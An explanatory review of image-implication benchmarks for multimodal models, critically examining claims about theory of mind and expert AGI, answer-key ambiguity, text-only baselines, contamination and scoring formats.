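# Theory of mind and expert AGI as goals of image-implication benchmarks for multimodal models

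## What image-implication tests ask and what their authors claim

An image-implication benchmark is a set of test questions about what pictures mean. The pictures are cartoons, posters, memes, paintings and logos. The benchmarks are usually used to test multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text (also called MLLMs, LMMs or VLMs). Several research groups have published such benchmarks since 2024. Some of them claim that the task requires reasoning about other minds and that their benchmarks bring the field closer to AI with the general abilities of a human expert.

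A single item shows what the models have to do. It comes from CII-Bench, a benchmark of Chinese images that Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) presented in *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?* In a comic of several panels, a person tries again and again to put out a candle with a feather. The question is what metaphor the image contains, and the model must choose one of six answers. In paraphrase:

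- (A) Some people chase things blindly without considering their own circumstances.
- (B) Putting out a candle with a feather is an imaginative idea, and the comic satirises unrealistic, reckless attempts.
- (C) Everyone has the right to follow fashion.
- (D) Putting out a candle with a feather is an imaginative idea, and such innovation deserves praise even though it failed.
- (E) The repeated attempts are a tribute to perseverance.
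- (F) The unreasonable act satirises people who try things blindly, without thinking them through.

Surface content is what an image literally shows, including objects, people, written text, layout and actions. Here it is a person, a feather, a candle and a string of failures. Image implication is the meaning an image conveys beyond that, such as a metaphor, a criticism or a joke. Answers B, D, E and F are all based on the same surface content but differ on whether the cartoonist admires the attempt (D and E) or mocks it (B and F). A model could therefore describe every panel perfectly and still be unable to tell which answer is right. The annotators labelled the comic's emotion "negative", which is evidence against D and E, and its difficulty "easy", meaning easy for a human viewer. The "easy" label is a little surprising, since A, B and F all criticise rash behaviour and differ mostly in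 wording.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. Psychologists classify it by order, which is the number of mental states nested in one another. "The person believes the feather will work" is a first-order thought about the comic. "The cartoonist thinks the person believes the feather will work" is second-order, and "the cartoonist wants readers to notice that the person believes the feather will work" is third-order. "Higher-order" theory of mind means second order and above.

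A viewer might use theory of mind to answer the question about the candle comic, working out what the cartoonist intended and choosing a mocking answer on that basis. But a viewer might also reach the same answer without thinking about anyone's mind, just by knowing that comics about people failing in silly ways usually make fun of them. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capacity its makers say it measures. A correct answer is evidence of theory of mind only to the extent that a test-taker without theory of mind would tend to get it wrong.

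Expert artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at the level of highly skilled adults across a wide range of tasks.

### Three claims and where they stand

Besides CII-Bench, three works matter most. In *II-Bench*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested 20 multimodal models on 1,434 six-option questions in English about 1,222 images. CII-Bench follows the same plan, with 800 questions about 698 images from the Chinese internet. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced DEEPEVAL in *Can Large Multimodal Models Uncover Deep Semantics Behind Images?* It has three four-option questions for each of 1,001 cartoons, in which a model must choose the right description, the right title and the deeper meaning. In *MetaphorStar*, Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) trained a family of models on true-or-false statements about the II-Bench images and made a test from the same kind of statements.

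Three claims recur in these papers, though not every paper makes all three. Where a paper puts them matters, because many readers read only the abstract and conclusion.

| | The task needs theory of mind | The benchmark is a step toward expert AGI | Models handle surface content but miss implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (II-Bench) | Related work | Abstract, conclusion | Conclusion |
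| Zhang and colleagues (CII-Bench) | Related work | Abstract, conclusion | Introduction, section on paintings |
| Yang and colleagues (DEEPEVAL) | Not made | Not made | Abstract, results |
| Zhang, Niu and Li (MetaphorStar) | Abstract, introduction, related work | Not made | Abstract, introduction |

**Theory of mind.** Liu and colleagues write in their related-work section that understanding implication is harder than ordinary image understanding, "necessitating multi-hop reasoning ability and theory of mind (ToM)". (Multi-hop reasoning means reaching an answer through several linked inferences.) They give six citations for this sentence but no argument. Zhang and colleagues have nearly the same sentence in their own related-work section, with "sophisticated" in front of "theory of mind". In the abstract of a February 2026 paper, Zhang, Niu and Li attribute the failures of multimodal models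 to the task's demand for several abilities, including theory of mind, "which current models lack". They repeat the point in the introduction and related-work section, citing II-Bench and CII-Bench for it both times. They thus treat as a finding a remark that the two benchmark papers, less than two years earlier, had supported only with citations.

None of the three teams tested the link to theory of mind. Liu and colleagues ran their models in up to eight settings: four with zero to three worked examples, one with an instruction to reason step by step, and three with a hint about the image's domain, emotional tone or rhetorical device. No setting changed what a model had to infer about anybody's beliefs or intentions. Expert annotators then sorted a sample of mistakes by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, into seven categories. The largest was misread metaphors, at 36%, and none was for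 wrong guesses about what someone thinks or wants. A model could misread a metaphor because it misjudged the artist's intention or because it didn't know the symbol, and the categories do not separate the two. Zhang and colleagues used the same eight settings for CII-Bench, also tested language models without the images, and sorted errors into five categories, again with none for wrong guesses about what someone thinks or wants.

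The MetaphorStar experiments had a better chance of showing whether models fail because they lack theory of mind, since they involved training and could have checked whether models that improved also gained theory of mind. Zhang, Niu and Li tested their models on about two dozen other benchmarks, covering mathematics, visual puzzles, diagrams and text in images, but none tested theory of mind. They attribute the gains on those benchmarks to practice in multi-hop abstract reasoning, without appealing to theory of mind. A proper test of the claim would need, at least, questions that depend on somebody's mental state and equally hard questions that do not.

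**Expert AGI.** This claim appears at the beginning and end of the benchmark papers. Liu and colleagues end their abstract with the hope that II-Bench will inspire better models, "advancing the journey towards expert artificial general intelligence (AGI)". In their conclusion, they state more firmly that the development of II-Bench "represents a significant milestone in the journey towards achieving Expert AGI", and also "a step into higher-order theory of mind". Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that CII-Bench "brings us closer to achieving expert artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and promotes the study of higher-order theory of mind in models. In the slides for their NeurIPS 2024 talk, Liu and colleagues listed AGI under "Motivation" and again on a closing slide headed "Future", but did not mention theory of mind.

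The phrase "expert AGI" had already appeared in the title of MMMU, a 2023 benchmark built from exam and textbook questions with pictures. Ge Zhang and Wenhao Huang co-wrote that paper as well as II-Bench and CII-Bench, so the phrase may be little more than a habit of wording. No experiment in either of the later papers bears on the claim, and it is hard to see how an accuracy score could, since neither paper defines expert AGI or explains how a score on cartoons relates to the rest of it. The limitations sections of both papers also weaken the claim. In the II-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues concede that the benchmark covers "only a portion of human knowledge" and that its metrics may not capture everything an advanced system can do.

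II-Bench also uses "higher-order" in two senses. Its abstract and introduction refer to higher-order perception, defined as "nuanced emotional understanding and profound meaning extraction". Its conclusion refers to higher-order theory of mind, which technically means thoughts about thoughts. The paper cited for the perception term is about higher-order theory of mind, so the two ideas seem to have been run together from the start. Annotators for both benchmarks labelled every image for difficulty, domain, image type, emotion and rhetorical device, but they did not label any question for the number of nested mental states it involves. The scores therefore cannot show which questions, if any, involve second-order reasoning.

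**Surface content and implication.** Liu and colleagues conclude that models "are good at understanding the surface content of image", while the gap to people on implication is "still huge". This claim is much easier to test, because a model can be given both sorts of question and its scores compared. Their main experiment supports the part about the gap, as of mid-2024. The best of the 20 models, Qwen-VL-MAX, answered 74.8% of the questions correctly, and people averaged 90.3%. Newer models do better. *Let Androids Dream* (Zhang and Niu, 2025), since updated with newer models, reports 81.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, on the full II-Bench test set. On 50 harder English questions that Zhang and Niu picked from that set, the best models they ran reached 88%, though there is no human score for that subset.

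II-Bench gives no score to support the first half of the sentence, that models are good at surface content. It includes some questions about details but does not report their results separately. The closest evidence is its breakdown of GPT-4V's mistakes, which is mixed. About 15% were surface-level readings, which fits the claim. Another 32% were details the model got wrong or overlooked, and most of those look like failures on surface content.

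The claims in the CII-Bench and MetaphorStar papers have a similar weakness. In the CII-Bench paper, Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o sees only the surface of traditional Chinese paintings, based on an average grade of 2.71 out of 5 for its descriptions of 130 of them. But the grading scale combines plain description with cultural depth, so a middling grade does not show which was missing. In the MetaphorStar paper, Zhang, Niu and Li used statements about both basic visual facts and meaning. They could have compared the two directly, but they reported a single score for both.

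Yang and colleagues did run the comparison. In 2024, GPT-4V picked the right description for 96.5% of 1,001 cartoons and the right deeper meaning for 63.1% of the same cartoons. People scored 100% and 93% on samples of 100 questions. The wrong options in the two tasks came from different procedures, which may explain some of the difference. Still, this experiment was designed to test the claim, and the other two claims have no comparable experiment. Of the four teams, only this one mentions neither theory of mind nor AGI. The most ambitious phrase in its DEEPEVAL paper is about moving from "perceptual intelligence to cognitive intelligence".

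### How common the framing is

Work on neighbouring tasks often contrasts seeing with interpreting. *Seeing is Not Understanding*, a 2025 benchmark paper, draws the contrast in its title. *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026) introduces 2,000 questions about images that evoke a concept through associated objects, and criticises most benchmarks for assessing what models see and not how they interpret it. In *ViMU*, Li and Wang (2026) apply the contrast to video and report that most frontier models score below 50% overall on metaphor, irony and social meaning.

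The papers agree less on what to call the ability that models lack. Li and Wang call it understanding subtext. *YesBut* (2024) is about satire comprehension, and *Humor in Pixels* (2025), which uses 2,800 online comics, is about humour comprehension. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) treats explaining New Yorker cartoon captions as a test of reasoning, and reports that scores on it correlate well with scores on other reasoning benchmarks. In the MetaphorStar results, however, Zhang, Niu and Li saw hardly any difference between reasoning models and general ones on multiple-choice questions about implication. The tests differ enough that both findings could be right. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) includes theory of mind as one item in a bibliography of humour psychology, but its method builds on a different idea, the resolution of incongruity.

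The strong wording, that the task *necessitates* theory of mind, comes from a small group of researchers. Chenhao Zhang, for example, is an author of II-Bench, CII-Bench and MetaphorStar. The group has not kept to that wording. In the updated *Let Androids Dream*, Zhang and Niu, two of the three MetaphorStar authors, attribute models' failures to "missing context", by which they mean cultural, social or rhetorical conventions that a model has stored but does not use, and outside facts that it never learned. They come closest to theory of mind in an appendix, where they write that connecting an image with its background "resembles the social inference involved in interpreting intent", and add that they use such analogies only to motivate their design.

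On that account, a model that misreads the candle comic may simply not have recalled the convention that makes the comic a joke. This explanation requires no claim about other minds, but it does not rule out the older diagnosis, since knowing what a cartoonist is likely to mean could also count as context.

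## How the images, questions and answer keys are made

A model that picks the right answer about the candle comic may have inferred what the cartoonist meant, recalled a convention, or used a hint in the wording of the options. How often a model can rely on such hints depends on how the test was built. Several people worked on both II-Bench and CII-Bench, and the two benchmarks were built in nearly the same steps.

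### From raw images to questions

Collectors for II-Bench gathered 20,150 images from the web. Liu and colleagues list some of the sites, which include Pinterest, the entertainment site Bored Panda and the pages of illustrators such as Davide Bonazzi and Asaf Hanuka. For CII-Bench, Zhang and colleagues started from 17,695 images, drawn from places such as Chinese meme collections and the Palace Museum's online gallery of paintings. Both teams then applied three filters:

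1. Software compared the images pixel by pixel and removed duplicates and close variants.
2. Text-recognition software measured how much of each image consisted of writing, and the teams dropped images above a limit. Neither team reports what the limit was.
3. People looked at the remaining images and discarded those without an implication.

The limit on text keeps the benchmarks focused on pictures, since a comic that makes its point in a long speech bubble would mostly test reading. Some images still contain text, as in an II-Bench question that asks what the words and pictures in a meme about the actor Brendan Fraser suggest about fame.

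Because human screening leaves only images that have an implication, a model never has to decide whether an image has one. Neither team discusses this side effect. A model can usually rule out a plain description among the options without using the image. Outside a test, people have to decide all the time whether there is a hidden meaning, and these benchmarks can hardly detect when a model finds one that isn't there.

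Student annotators then labelled each image and wrote an explanation of what it means. In II-Bench, these explanations average about 170 words. The annotators also wrote one to three questions per image, each with one right answer and five wrong options, called distractors. For CII-Bench, the annotators first practised on a shared batch of images and discussed their disagreements. Two of them then annotated each image, and a third party reviewed it if their versions differed significantly. The annotators also looked up cultural background when an image required it.

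| | II-Bench | CII-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 20,150 | 17,695 |
| Left after the three filters | Fewer than 2,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Images in the benchmark | 1,222 (6% of raw) | 698 (4% of raw) |
| Questions | 1,434 | 800 |
| Questions in the test set | 1,399 | 765 |
| Student annotators | 50 | 30 |
| People validating each question | At least 4 | At least 5 |

The answer key therefore comes from a student's interpretation of the image, which other students checked. Neither team mentions asking an artist what a picture was supposed to mean. If testing theory of mind means asking a model to infer the artist's intention, the key is itself a guess at that intention, and a model scores well by agreeing with the annotators, even if they guessed wrong.

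### One right answer for images with several readings

A six-option question with one correct answer requires the image to have one best reading. Both teams acknowledge in their limitations sections that this is doubtful. Liu and colleagues write that subjective elements "can lead to varying interpretations", and Zhang and colleagues say nearly the same. The teams chose these images because they need interpreting, so some disagreement was inevitable.

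Both papers give rules for checking the questions but not the results of the checks, such as how often annotators chose the same answer before discussing it, so it is hard to say how much they disagreed. For II-Bench, the team revised each question until at least four of five reviewers agreed that it was accurate, reasonable and difficult. For CII-Bench, at least five annotators validated each question, and the team settled differences by consensus. The final agreement is weak evidence about the images, because the team kept working until it was reached. The CII-Bench paper does report 98% consistency between human and model graders, but that figure is for grades given to descriptions of paintings, not for answer keys. Liu and colleagues give the minimum number of validators per question as three in their preprint and four in the conference version, yet the question counts and scores are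 the same in both.

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by guessing:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, about 1/6 with six options. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Treating the people who took the test as one rater and the answer key as the other gives a rough substitute for the missing figure, with p_o equal to human accuracy. Kappa is then about 0.88 for II-Bench, where people averaged 90.3%, and about 0.74 for CII-Bench, where three Chinese PhD students averaged 78.2%. The same three students averaged 65.9% on CII-Bench's questions about Chinese traditional culture, which gives a kappa of 0.59.

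A person can miss the key by misreading the image or by reading it differently from the annotators, and these values don't separate the two. On II-Bench, differing interpretations seem to be a small problem overall. The best human participant matched the key on 98.2% of questions, disagreeing on about 25 of the 1,399 in the test set. Since this person was not on the annotation team, most of the keys can't be arbitrary.

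The human scores on CII-Bench are more worrying, as the best participant reached only 81.0% overall and 66.7% on traditional culture. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores on traditional culture to missing knowledge. That is surely part of the reason, since a viewer who doesn't know what a plum branch stands for can't read a painting that depends on it. But people scored only 67.7% on the separate "art" domain, where a gap in knowledge of traditional culture is a less obvious explanation. They did much better on society (82.7%), the environment (84.0%) and politics (87.7%), where images tend to carry a plainer message. If art is open to more readings, that would explain the pattern at least as easily.

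In the printed examples, too, several options can seem plausible. One CII-Bench painting shows a person alone in a snowy landscape. The options include serene detachment from worldly matters, loneliness from lacking a kindred spirit, longing for family and home, and plain sadness, all of which a solitary figure in the snow commonly suggests. The annotators labelled the painting's emotion "positive", which favours detachment, but models in the standard setting (and, presumably, people) did not see the label. An example from the art domain asks what a distant island suggests. The options include a spiritual refuge, a far-off but reachable goal, unknown territory and inner peace. The annotators rated that image "easy".

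II-Bench has such items too. Liu and colleagues print one question, about what a glowing eye symbolises, as a worked example for models. The key is the unending watchfulness of authority. Two of the distractors are the constant presence of surveillance in society and the ever-present gaze of social norms. It is hard to imagine a drawing that makes the key right and the surveillance distractor wrong, since watchful authorities mostly watch through surveillance. The team drew its example questions at random from the benchmark, so this was not a rejected item.

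The checking procedure may have increased the number of questions with more than one defensible answer. Reviewers for II-Bench sent back questions that were not challenging enough, and the easiest way to make a multiple-choice question harder is to move a distractor closer to the right answer. If the distractor gets too close, it becomes a right answer too. Zhang and colleagues say that CII-Bench has distractors at both surface and deep levels, and they attribute 25% of a sample of GPT-4o's mistakes to "over-inference", in which the model chose a more exaggerated, abstract reading over a narrower one. Some of those were no doubt mistakes, but others may have been readings that a reasonable viewer would defend.

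The human participants' individual answers would help to settle this. If the wrong answers to a question were spread over the five distractors, people probably lacked the knowledge and guessed, but if most were the same distractor, the key is probably wrong. Until someone publishes these answers, a difference of a few points between two models on CII-Bench's art or traditional culture questions should carry little weight.

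### Answering without the image

Options can also be too easy to tell apart. The standard check is a text-only baseline, the score of a model that sees the question and options but not the image. Random guessing among six options scores 16.7% on average.

Zhang and colleagues ran three text-only language models on CII-Bench in 2024. Llama-3-8B scored 21.7%, DeepSeek-67B 27.1% and Qwen2-7B 32.5%. The researchers quote the middle score and conclude that the benchmark is "highly dependent on visual content". They are right that most questions need the image, but all three models scored above chance. Random guessing on 800 questions would score within about 2.6 points of 16.7% 95% of the time.

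Qwen2-7B scored 15.8 points above chance without the images. That is about a third of the margin for the best multimodal model in the paper, Qwen2-VL-72B, which scored 64.4%, or 47.7 points above chance. It is nearly half the margin for Qwen2-VL-7B, which scored 49.6% and is a fairer comparison because it is a multimodal model of the same family and nominal size. The weakest multimodal model in the paper, Qwen-VL-Chat, scored 34.3% with the images, less than two points more than Qwen2-7B without them.

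The II-Bench results are more striking, though they have had less attention. Liu and colleagues tested three multimodal models with and without the images, and reported the results in an appendix that the preprint lacks.

| Benchmark | Model without image | Score without image | Compared with | Score with image | Share of distance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II-Bench | DeepSeek-VL-7B | 36.8% | Same model | 60.3% | 46% |
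| II-Bench | Qwen-VL-Chat | 38.0% | Same model | 53.4% | 58% |
| II-Bench | Idefics2-8B | 47.8% | Same model | 67.7% | 61% |
| CII-Bench | Llama-3-8B | 21.7% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.4% | 11% |
| CII-Bench | DeepSeek-67B | 27.1% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.4% | 22% |
| CII-Bench | Qwen2-7B | 32.5% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.4% | 33% |
| CII-Bench | Qwen2-7B | 32.5% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.6% | 48% |

Without the images, Idefics2 still got almost half the questions right, nearly three times the chance rate and slightly more than the 47.3% that another model in the study, InstructBLIP-T5-XL, scored with them. Liu and colleagues nonetheless comment that the models "perform badly without the images", though their paper cites MMStar, a 2024 benchmark, for the warning that models can answer some benchmarks' questions without images.

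The shares in the table show that scores become informative only well above 16.7%. On II-Bench, a model could score in the high forties without seeing the images. A model that does see them doesn't necessarily get the share of its answers listed in the table from the text, because it may use the image even where it doesn't need to.

These baselines may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues gave the text-only models the same prompts as the others, so the models had to answer questions about a picture they couldn't see. Both teams count a response without a recognisable option as wrong, so a model that pointed out the missing picture and declined to choose would have got no marks. A smaller worry is that the baselines could be too high. If the keys fall on some letters more often than others, a model that favours those letters will beat 16.7% for that reason alone, and neither paper reports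 how the keys are distributed.

II-Bench is much easier than CII-Bench to answer without the images. This may be partly because the two teams tested different models, but the questions also differ. CII-Bench annotators gave every image the same default question about what it implies, which contains no information about the particular image. If all 698 images have this question, it makes up 87% of the 800 questions. II-Bench questions often describe the picture. One is about what social commentary Barry's choice of costume at a party might represent, so a model can infer from the question alone that there is a party, a costume and probably an embarrassing scene.

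An option's tone could also hint at the answer. Zhang and colleagues observe that the options in CII-Bench typically include positive, negative and neutral readings, and they use this to explain why telling a model the image's emotion raises its score. Positive images make up 32% of CII-Bench but only 14% of II-Bench. If the II-Bench options vary in tone in the same way, a model can rule out the positive ones and usually be correct.

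Some hints come from the options themselves. In the candle comic from CII-Bench, four of the six options refer to someone trying to put out a candle with a feather, and together they show that the person tried repeatedly and failed. A model can therefore get most of the surface content from the options without the picture. If it has also learned that comics about silly failures tend to be satirical, it can rule out the two options that praise the attempt, and the one about fashion is easy to rule out. That leaves three options, which raises the chance of a correct guess from one in six to one in three.

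The blind model in this example inferred the meaning of a scene from a verbal description, which is much of what the benchmark is supposed to test. In other cases, a model may succeed without such inference, for example by choosing the right answer because it is longer or more cautiously worded than the others. A text-only score cannot distinguish these cases. It therefore shows how far a test depends on vision, but not how far it depends on understanding implication, let alone on theory of mind.

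The CII-Bench results by domain fit the idea that knowledge of conventions helps. All three text-only models scored highest in the environment domain, where Qwen2-7B reached 40.7%. Posters about the environment nearly always warn about damage to nature, so a model can guess the message from the genre. The domain has only 51 images, so this evidence is suggestive at most. But the multimodal models also tended to score highly there, and some of their apparent skill at reading environmental images may be familiarity with the usual message.

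### Better controls since 2025

Newer benchmark studies test more combinations of image, question and options. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) runs multiple-choice items under four conditions: with everything, without the question, without the image, and with only the options. It keeps the options in their original order throughout, so a preference for certain letters could still affect the results. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark for multimodal models, also includes runs without the image and runs without the question, citing earlier evidence that language models can do well on multiple-choice tests from the options alone. The II-Bench and CII-Bench teams report no runs without the question or with only the options. An options-only run would help to locate the hints. If a model does as well with only the options as with the question and options together,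 the hint lies in the options, and rewriting the questions will not help.

Removing the options is a more drastic remedy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive visual reasoning, requires written answers instead. Researchers ran the strongest model they had, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, three times on each of the 522 tasks without the images and videos. It passed only four tasks (under 1%) on all three attempts, but 67 (13%) at least once. The researchers attributed most of these passes to luck on questions with two plausible answers. Repeating the attempts helped separate lucky guesses from questions that the model can reliably answer without the images or videos.

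Even in that study, the wording of some questions revealed the answer. One asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported the answer. The phrases "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" were enough for the blind model to answer that it was a flash flood or mudslide. As evidence, it invented exposed roots and broken logs, which happened to match the image. II-Bench's questions about the glowing eye and Barry's costume carry the same risk, and their answer options could give further hints.

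The blind tests of II-Bench and CII-Bench used models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small. Larger models did not always score higher, as the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did worse than Qwen2-7B. Still, a 2026 model encodes far more knowledge of satire and memes than either, and might score higher on the text alone. Zhang and Niu report a score of 81.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on II-Bench, which would be easier to interpret next to a blind run of the same model.

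### Whether models have seen the test before

A model can also do well because its training data included the material, a problem known as contamination. The data may have contained the image from the web along with a caption, an article or comments explaining it, or it may have contained the benchmark's own questions and answers.

Liu and colleagues took some precautions against both. They tried to collect recent images and had annotators write all the questions from scratch. They also argue that a model that had seen an image would still be unlikely to answer a question about its deeper meaning. That seems too optimistic, because people who post satirical illustrations and memes often explain them, and that explanation is the answer to the question. Collectors avoided sites that forbid copying, which was right but probably favoured images that circulate freely and so end up in training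 data. CII-Bench includes famous old paintings, which could not be recent and which scholars have been explaining for a long time.

Whether this kind of exposure is a flaw depends on what CII-Bench is meant to test. Educated people also learn what paintings mean from sources such as museum websites, so the exposure is not a problem in a test of cultural knowledge. But an answer learned this way is not evidence of theory of mind, because the model can repeat somebody else's interpretation without working out what the painter meant.

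It is a problem if a model has seen the questions and answers in training. The II-Bench paper also uses low scores on the blind test, which withholds the images, to conclude that there is "no risk of data leakage", but the scores don't establish this. The test can catch a model that memorised the questions as text, but it may miss one that learned them together with the images, because that model may need to see an image to recall the answer. Even if the reasoning were sound, the scores could not rule out contamination in later models.

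Multimodal Art Projection has posted the images and data files for *CII-Bench* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. II-Bench is on the same site. It is less clear how widely the test answers have spread. In June 2024, Liu and colleagues opened a server where developers can submit results for scoring, which organisers often do to keep answers private. But the II-Bench paper prints three example questions with their answers and discusses 77 more cases in an appendix.

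Later projects also reuse the images. Zhang and Niu built a smaller test, S100, from 50 II-Bench images and 50 CII-Bench images, each with one six-option question. A model that had learned the original items would have an advantage on S100 too, so a good S100 score does not independently confirm a good score on the older benchmarks. Zhang, Niu and Li also used II-Bench images to train MetaphorStar. Anyone who tests such a model on II-Bench would first have to check that its training left out the test images.

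*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) offers a better way to look for contamination, which is to change the content of test items. A model that can do the task should still do well on the altered items, while one that memorised the originals should do worse. To check the method, researchers deliberately trained versions of two multimodal models, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, on benchmark items using four training strategies, then tested them on 440 hand-filtered images. The method identified the contaminated models with all four strategies. It also worked on a larger LLaVA model and on another benchmark, where a model trained on one variant of the items was tested on a counterfactual version.

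For the candle comic, the method might mean redrawing the last panel so that the feather puts out the flame. The comic would then praise persistence or imagination, and a model that still chose satire would show that its answer didn't depend on that panel. Doing this for hundreds of images would be harder than altering ordinary photographs, because a small change can leave a cartoon with no point, and someone would have to write and check a new answer key for each one.

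## How answers are scored

Researchers have used three formats to test models on images like the candle comic. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks one of six readings. In a true-or-false set, it judges a series of statements about the image. In an open question, it writes its own interpretation, which another language model grades against a human-written reference answer. A model can do well in one format and badly in another, partly because the formats score answers differently.

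### Multiple choice

The main score on II-Bench and CII-Bench is accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. A program searches each response for a letter from A to F. On II-Bench, a response in which it finds no letter counts as wrong. Liu and colleagues report that, with the standard prompt, this happened less than 2% of the time for most models, but 4.2% for GPT-4V and 7.0% for Qwen-VL-Chat. Some of GPT-4V's missing answers were refusals on the grounds that an image was harmful or the information was insufficient.

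Missing answers affect scores more when models reason at length. LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 73.8% with the standard prompt and 60.0% when Liu and colleagues asked it to think step by step, but 12.4% of its step-by-step responses contained no readable answer. It got about 68.5% of the readable ones right, so more than half of the drop may come from formatting. When the researchers checked responses without a readable answer by hand, they found models that wrote out the content of an option without its letter or chose several options, so a model could interpret an image correctly and get no marks.

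Accuracy also includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among six options on the rest. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)/6, and solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (a − 1/6) / (5/6)

Correcting for chance uses the same arithmetic as the kappa values above. It lowers the best model score in the original II-Bench paper from 74.8% to 69.8%, and the human average from 90.3% to 88.4%. The order of the models stays the same, but every gap between scores grows by a fifth.

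The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options, which is rarely true. A model that rules out three options for the candle comic and guesses among the others will be right a third of the time. Over many such questions, the formula would count 20% of the answers as known, although the model guessed every time. The correction also doesn't account for hints in the text. Idefics2-8B's corrected score on II-Bench is 61%, but it falls to 38% if the baseline is the model's score without the images instead of 1/6.

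Reordering the options can also change a language model's answers, as several studies that Zhang and Niu cite found. One remedy is to ask each question six times, moving every option through every position, and average the results. Zhang and Niu added open-ended questions to their tests partly because of this problem, but they report no runs with the options reordered.

Their test set, S100, also has only 50 questions in each language, so one question is worth two percentage points, and the margin of error on a score is 11 to 13 points. Differences in setup can matter even more. GPT-4o has three published scores on the same 50 English questions. Zhang and Niu first reported 74%, Zhang, Niu and Li list 60% on the web page for their MetaphorStar models, and Zhang and Niu later got 52% when they sent requests through a third-party service. They could not verify which version of the model the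 service ran and did not find the cause of the drop.

### True-or-false sets

MetaphorStar's short test, TFQ-Bench-Lite, has 492 statements about 50 images. Zhang, Niu and Li had GPT-4.1 write the statements from a description of each image and its accepted meaning, then checked them by hand. They report scores for 25 models, including 58% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 62% for MetaphorStar-3B, their smallest model. They write that this result indicates a "severe deficiency in existing top-tier MLLMs for this task".

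These scores seem to be percentages of 50 images rather than of the 492 statements. Flipping a coin would get about 50% of the statements right, yet 14 of the 25 models scored below 50%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0%. Getting every statement wrong would require identifying the correct answers and giving the opposite. All 25 scores are also even numbers, as expected if each image counts for 2%.

According to the README that Zhang, Niu and Li published with their code, an image counts as correct only if the model judges all its statements correctly, so nine out of ten scores zero. The paper does not mention this rule, and the models' web page labels the score column only "Acc".

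Because a model must judge every statement about an image correctly to get credit, its score is much lower than its accuracy on individual statements. If it judges each statement correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n statements right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and n = 10, it would score about 60%, slightly more than Gemini 3.0 Pro did.

The same formula can be run backwards, using the average of 9.84 statements per image, to estimate accuracy on single statements.

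| Model | Reported score | Images fully correct | Estimated accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 14 of 50 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 25 of 50 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 58% | 29 of 50 | 95% |
| MetaphorStar-3B | 62% | 31 of 50 | 95% |
| MetaphorStar-32B | 74% | 37 of 50 | 97% |

These estimates are probably too high, because errors tend to cluster. A model that mistakes the feather for a knife will misjudge several statements about the comic at once. Some limits hold even if errors aren't independent. Gemini 3.0 Pro failed 21 images, so it made at least 21 errors and judged at most 95.7% of statements correctly. If it got only half the statements right on those 21 images, its overall accuracy would still be about 79%. The true figure is probably between the two, and Zhang, Niu and Li could settle it by publishing the share of statements each model got right.

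Until then, a score of 58% is no evidence of a severe deficiency. The comparison with MetaphorStar-3B is even weaker evidence, since the two models differ by only two images, well within the margin of error. On the models' web page, Zhang, Niu and Li also list a score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a top model that the paper's table omits. It scored 68%, higher than MetaphorStar-3B. There is also no human baseline, and a careful person who gets one statement in twenty wrong would also score about 60%.

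The all-or-nothing rule prevents models from scoring well by guessing. Random guessing would get about one image in a thousand right. But the rule also makes weak models hard to tell apart. A model that judged 70% of statements correctly would have about a one-in-five chance of scoring zero on 50 images, so LLaVA's 0% doesn't show that it understood nothing.

Errors in the answer key also lower scores more under this rule. If 1% of the keys (about five statements) were wrong, a perfect model could fail five images and score 90%. The statements cover both surface content and implication, so a model that interprets the comic perfectly but misjudges one visual detail fails the whole image.

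### Open answers

In the open format, a model gets the image and a request to explain its deeper meaning. GPT-4o then grades the answer from 1 to 5, using the image and a reference answer from the benchmark's annotators. Zhang and Niu list five aspects for it to consider:

- **Surface-level information:** whether the answer picks up key elements such as people, colours and embedded text.
- **Emotional expression:** whether it identifies the emotion that the image conveys.
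- **Domain and context:** whether it places the image in its subject area and cultural background.
- **Rhetorical skills:** whether it recognises devices such as symbolism, contrast and personification.
- **Deep implications:** how well and how originally it interprets the metaphor.

The judge gives one overall grade, so readers can't tell on which aspect an answer lost points. A 1 means a superficial description that misses key elements. A 3 means an answer "generally close to the standard answer", with some relevant expression of deeper meaning. A 5 requires a comprehensive description, "unique insights" and close agreement with the reference.

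The scoring demands conflict. An unusually original reading is less likely to match the reference answer closely. The top grade also requires comprehensive description, although the researchers tell models to be concise and not to describe the image. Zhang and Niu reply that the surface aspect concerns whether an answer refers to the right elements, and that it applies to all systems equally. That makes the test fair in one sense, but it can still favour models that write more than they were asked to.

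None of the five aspects concerns what the artist intended or what a character believes. An answer about the candle comic could earn credit under "deep implications" for mentioning the artist's purpose, but it could also earn credit there for stating the moral without mentioning what anyone intended or believed.

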